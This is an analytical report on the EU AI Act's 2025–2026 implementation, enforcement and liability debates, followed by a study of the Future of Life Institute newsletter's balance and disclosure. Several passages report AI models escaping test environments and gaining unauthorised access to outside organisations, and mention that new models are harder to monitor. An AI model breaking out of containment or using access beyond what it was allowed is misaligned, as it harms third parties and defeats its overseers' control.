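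The narrower view is hard to fault as a reading of the Act, but it leaves a policy gap because a recruitment firm still cannot retrain the model it has bought, and the high-risk rules meant to protect job applicants are not yet in force. The taxonomy also gives the critics some support, since Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, like climate change, while a list headed by weapons and cyberattacks draws attention to sudden events.

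FLI submitted comments on the Code and on the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It also got part of what it had lost in 2024. Under the Code, signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when they cannot find qualified evaluators. This falls short of FLI's demand because the evaluators cannot stop a release. The requirement is also not evidence that the survey had an effect, since Uuk and colleagues themselves note that leading companies had already promised the White House outside testing and information sharing in 2023.

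### Delays for high-risk systems

Pressure for lighter rules grew while the experts were finishing the Code. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that complicated rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The case for delay was strongest for high-risk systems, because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to help companies comply.

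The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The version that Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. Some public bodies and companies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty now also begins in December 2027.

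The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. They had applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The part of the law that FLI had lobbied for therefore applied before the part the Commission had prioritised in its 2021 draft.

The Act still drew criticism. In August 2026 Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that its rules on labelling AI-generated content address a threat that never really materialised, and that the burden will fall on people who use the tools properly. He was not discussing the Act's duties on the most advanced models, where it had become difficult that summer to argue that there was no threat. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and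 gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### Enforcement begins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the office asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

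These requests are the mildest of the Commission's tools. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and can fine the company for ignoring it. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

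The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. FLI had wanted protection for whistleblowers since its first position paper. A company under investigation has a right to see the evidence against it, which could expose whoever supplied that evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, Uuk and Eliška Andrš supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file but asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. They also wanted equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The draft covers the office's powers over AI systems, under articles that the 2024 Act did not contain. The feedback is more technical than the institute's campaigns about extreme risk,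 but it bears on whether insiders will come forward.

By October the Commission had turned to the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

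In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and a recital states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. A model that attacks an outside company has also caused harm beyond the laboratory, whatever the purpose of the test. Nobody has yet argued either reading in court.

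On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) relays the theory behind the investigations in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which is that the incidents may amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

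Some thought this was too slow. The parliamentarian Axel Voss complained that companies were not doing enough to keep control of their models and that enforcement fell short. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported wider criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. In November three other organisations, including The Future Society, urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. FLI had proposed outside assessment before sale to fill that gap.

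### Who pays for the damage

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, so the Act does not compensate a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but withdrew it in early 2025. *The European approach to liability for the AI Age*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes the result as a critical gap in EU law. The updated Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap, but it compensates individuals, not businesses, and applies to products on the market, which may exclude a model still being tested.

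Uuk discussed the incidents in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, published on 18 October. He said that they had exposed gaps in the law, and that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large companies run experiments that can cause harm. He presented this mainly as the view of several parliamentarians, including Voss, the Green Kim van Sparrentak and the Social Democrat Brando Benifei. FLI made a similar argument in 2022 on behalf of small European firms.

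Liability rules would address one weakness of enforcement by letting victims sue without waiting for the Commission. They would also give developers a reason to contain their tests properly even if the research exemption covers those tests. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, gives a reason to doubt that the present arrangement is any better for business than more liability, which is usually said to discourage innovation. Developers face different national rules on fault, proof and damages, which small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford to navigate. This supports common rules, though not necessarily strict ones.

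Parliament has not settled whether to bring back the AI liability rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October that the parties that usually support the Commission's president were split on the question. One Green member responded to the argument about innovation by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

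## How the newsletter reports on a law its publisher lobbies on, 2022 to 2026

FLI started a website about the AI Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, in the same month that it published its first position paper on the law. Uuk's page *The AI Act* (2021) is dated 27 August. The newsletter probably followed in March or April 2022, if it was fortnightly from the start, because issue 19 covers the fortnight to 12 December 2022. FLI would then have launched it close to when it published its draft articles on general-purpose AI. The newsletter has stayed roughly fortnightly since, with issue 100 published on 20 April 2026 and issue 115 on 24 November.

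The newsletter has had an audio edition, eight or nine minutes long, since at least issue 52 in May 2024. It also has an interview podcast, *The EU AI Act Conversations*, and by October 2026 the publication was called *The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast*.

A version of the website with a 2026 copyright notice advertises over 40,000 subscribers and calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". Uuk's biography on Tech Policy Press, *Risto Uuk*, gives a later figure of over 45,000. According to the newsletter's footer, more than 60,000 professionals use the website's most popular resources every week. These are the institute's own figures, and none shows how many readers are officials.

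### How Uuk puts an issue together

Uuk opens the newsletter with official developments, then turns to what he calls analyses. Each item summarises one document or article in a paragraph and names its author and outlet. Recent issues link to the original. Uuk rarely comments on what he summarises.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, of 4 May 2026, has eight items. The first, from Politico, covers the collapse of talks on delaying the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus. Uuk summarises both positions. Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow sectoral laws instead of the AI Act, and the centre-left and several governments objected.

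The second item, from Euractiv, is less balanced. It gives four reasons that German Social Democrats offered against the change, but little more from Chancellor Friedrich Merz than his description of EU rules as a "corset" on industrial AI. The imbalance may come from Euractiv's article, since a letter from the Social Democrats was part of the story.

Two more Politico stories concern Mythos, a model Anthropic had decided not to release because it could exploit software flaws. Parliament had invited Anthropic to a hearing, and the company had briefed the Commission on the risks.

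In the first analysis, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, which works on EU AI policy, wants to combine British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. Next, 35 organisations and researchers complain that the AI Office has still not set up the Advisory Forum, civil society's formal channel for input on the Act's implementation. Times Higher Education then reports a warning that academics who mark students' work with ChatGPT could be breaking the law. The eighth item, in a separate tools section, promotes FLI's new AI Act Explorer, a website for navigating the Act's text. Uuk says FLI built it.

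The heading "Analyses" therefore covers an opinion article, an open call and an ordinary news report, and only the wording of each summary distinguishes them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is more careful. It put the word "opinion" at the top of Zenner and Hallensleben's *Don't abandon our values*, which argued against pausing the Act, and added a note that the IAPP is policy neutral. The opening lines of FLI's newsletter contain no such statement and describe its content only as "developments and analyses".

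### A count of nine issues

A sample of nine issues, containing 57 items, gives some measure of the balance: *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), *#60* (2024), *#77* and *#84* (2025), and *#99*, *#101*, *#103*, *#109* and *#112* (2026). The table counts an item as an argument if its source argues for or against a change in the rules or in how the authorities apply them. It counts journalists' reports of such demands as news, along with official documents and company announcements.

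| Issue | Items | News and official documents | Explainers, research, tools | Arguments for stricter rules or fuller enforcement | Arguments for lighter rules | Other arguments | Items by FLI or its staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 77 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 84 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
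| 101 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 103 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 109 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 112 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 27 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the items are news, official documents or explainers. Twelve items argue for stricter rules or fuller enforcement, and two argue for lighter rules. Some of the twelve are debatable, such as Mozilla's summary of an event it had organised on general-purpose AI, but without the four weakest cases the ratio would still be four to one. One of the two arguments for lighter rules is a letter from OpenAI about California's laws, not the EU's. The other, in issue 19, is from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which argued that the draft would wrongly classify many smartphones and other connected devices as high-risk.

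The nine issues are a non-random sample of about one in thirteen of those published. More than half are from 2026, and none is from 2023, when FLI was lobbying on the final text and an editor at FLI would have been most tempted to take sides. The sample can reveal a large imbalance in recent years, but it is too small to show whether the balance has changed.

### Wording

Uuk's sentences are mostly fair. Uuk uses "argues", "reports" and "warns" throughout, so a reader can usually tell whose opinion an item contains. FLI's monthly bulletin for supporters reads very differently. When France proposed covering general-purpose AI in May 2022, Jones called it a "major FLI position" and reminded readers that FLI had advocated the change since the first draft. In December, when the Council adopted a text that covered these systems, Uuk gave the subject one sentence in a long summary and did not mention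 FLI. Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) came out in the same fortnight and promoted new FLI papers on AI liability and on Europe's dependence on China and America, while Issue 19 of Uuk's newsletter included nothing by FLI.

Uuk sometimes fails to attribute claims when condensing an argument. Issue 77 summarises an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, into how technology companies influenced the Code of Practice. Uuk opens the summary with "According to an investigation", but writes in the last sentence that Big Tech has "successfully weaponised the US government" without attributing that judgement to the campaigners. In issue 84, the law professor Anu Bradford argues that President Trump's deregulation cannot shield American companies from foreign rules. Uuk credits her in the item but states her conclusion as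 fact in the subtitle.

Lapses of this kind do not always favour regulation. In issue 112, Uuk summarises a New York Times article and writes that the AI Act "has become a cautionary tale", without attributing the claim in that sentence. The line is unhelpful to an organisation that wants the Act enforced, which suggests that haste often causes these lapses.

Titles and subtitles are a bigger problem because many subscribers will read nothing else. Issue 74 had the title "Human Rights Are Not Optional", which reads as a slogan. The subtitle of issue 109, on the hidden marks that the Act now requires in AI-generated text, said that experts "reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing". Uuk mentions in the text that the two experts had co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on the subject, and one of them conceded that quality does suffer in passages shorter than about 150 words.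 Issue 96 had an even-handed subtitle, which said that industry groups welcomed the Omnibus but wanted more, and that civil society organisations were warning against it.

### Choice of items

Nobody has figures for how many articles and letters were available from each side to compare with the six-to-one ratio. Campaign groups and academics publish a great deal, while companies can make their case in private meetings. Even an editor who picked at random might include more arguments for regulation than against it.

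The sample also leaves out much of what readers learn about the case for lighter rules, because they learn it from news items. Issue 60 covers the objections of Meta, OpenAI and Google to a California safety bill, and a trade association's worry that the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws. Issue 84 opens with Germany's efforts to reduce "overregulation". Supporters of strict rules often get a paragraph to set out their reasoning, while their opponents get a sentence or two in a story about someone else.

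Uuk usually chooses official news for his subtitles. Of the twelve issues in the newsletter's archive for July to December 2025, eight have subtitles about something the Commission or the standards bodies had done, said or were expected to do. A ninth announced that the duties on general-purpose models now applied. The other three are the one based on Bradford's argument, one on gaps in the rules for chatbots that simulate intimacy, and one on doubts about whether OpenAI's GPT-5 complied with the Act.

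Issue 81, "Pause the AI Act?", is among the eight. In June 2025, dozens of start-ups and investors asked the EU to pause the Act, as Nugent recounts in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, and the heads of larger companies did the same in July. Uuk's subtitle quoted a Commission spokesman's answer that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". That answer was the week's news, and it also suited FLI. The issue got 163 likes, while none of the other eleven got more than 24. In November, when the Commission was about to propose a delay after all, Uuk put that in the subtitle too, so he followed the Commission's position both times.

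Issue 69, of 20 January 2025, was titled "Big Tech and AI Standards". The title probably refers to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), published that month, which found that the European bodies writing the Act's technical standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The subject deserved attention because these standards spell out what the high-risk rules require in practice. If the title refers to that report, Uuk featured the same campaign group prominently twice in four months. The second time, in issue 77, he followed its allegations with a Euronews story in which the Commission maintained that all participants had had equal opportunities.

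Issue 78, of 27 May 2025, is the clearest case of self-interest. It was titled "Cutting Red Tape", and in the subtitle "Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi argue" that Europe should become competitive by cutting bureaucracy rather than AI safeguards. Tamkivi is an Estonian technology investor. At the time, the Commission was considering whether to simplify the Act. Uuk opened the text with official news, a report published by the Commission on two public consultations, but gave the issue's most visible line to his own opinion. The subtitle does present this as the two men's argument. An outside editor might still have asked whether it was the most important development of that fortnight.

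The subtitle of issue 115 mentioned an open letter calling for full enforcement of the rules on the most advanced models. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the letter, and two members of the European Parliament and several researchers also signed it. FLI was not among the organisations named. Uuk's summary attributes each demand properly, but his subtitle calls the signatories "civil society", a term that also covers groups with different priorities.

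Four of the 57 items are FLI's own work: a guide to whistleblowing, an overview of enforcement powers, the AI Act Explorer and a guide to the transparency rules. All four are practical, and none argues for a policy. No item in the nine issues reports on FLI's lobbying or on criticism of the institute. Issue 99 relays Amnesty International's figure of €7 million for Amazon's annual lobbying budget but does not give FLI's, which is far smaller.

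### Disclosure

Each of the nine issues names the Future of Life Institute as publisher in its first sentence, and all four FLI items identify the institute. None of those first sentences mentions that FLI lobbies on the law. The description of the audio edition and the website's *About us* page give FLI's number in the EU transparency register, refer to "policy engagement", and say that FLI works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions. A reader who knows what the register is can infer that FLI lobbies, but neither text describes what FLI has asked for in the Act.

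The newsletter leaves some smaller connections unmentioned. Issue 99 summarises recommendations on the Omnibus by Koen Holtman and a colleague at the AI Standards Lab. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg's *Standard Setting* (2022) records that Holtman had also updated a guide on FLI's website with Tekla Emborg of FLI. Uuk's list of recommended newsletters includes one by Mark Brakel, described as "unaffiliated with any of the major AI companies". The description is accurate but omits that Brakel runs FLI's policy work. The list also includes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical of much of the concern about extreme risk.

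A hurried visitor could take artificialintelligenceact.eu for an official site. Its address is the law's name followed by the EU's suffix, which private organisations may also use. It offers a compliance checker and guides for small businesses, and Uuk says it is among the top results in searches for the AI Act. In issue 84 he calls it simply "the AI Act website". The Commission's page on the Act is on the europa.eu domain and carries the Commission's logo, while FLI's site has a footer naming the institute. The footer is accurate, but visitors would be more likely to notice a line at the top of each page.

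### Who benefits

The newsletter is useful to people outside the big companies and law firms. Two of the links in issue 112 lead to Politico's subscription service for professionals, and the Politico reporter Pieter Haeck wrote or co-wrote seven of the 57 items. A start-up or small charity gets the substance of this reporting free. The website serves business too. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, for example, a working group of companies that adopted the Act's rules early complains about how vaguely the law defines a "substantial modification".

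After issue 77, a reader pointed out that Spain had appointed 12 bodies to protect fundamental rights, not the 22 that Uuk had taken from Euronews, and linked to the government's list. A digest can repeat its sources' errors, but readers can catch them by comparing its summaries with the originals.

The opposing suspicion is that the newsletter earns goodwill for a lobbyist. Every fortnight it puts Uuk's name in front of people he wants to persuade, and he is useful to them whether or not they agree with FLI. His biography lists the newsletter and the website as credentials, so they evidently help his standing as an expert. They plausibly also help him gain access to the Commission or Parliament, but this is undocumented. The description of the newsletter as policymakers' "go-to resource" comes from FLI's own advertising.

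Both accounts can be true, because the goodwill depends on the quality of the service. If Uuk misreported the Commission or Politico, the officials and journalists among his readers would notice, and FLI would lose the trust that makes the newsletter worth its cost. He therefore has a strong reason to summarise accurately, but much less reason to make a balanced selection of articles, because subscribers cannot see the ones he left out.
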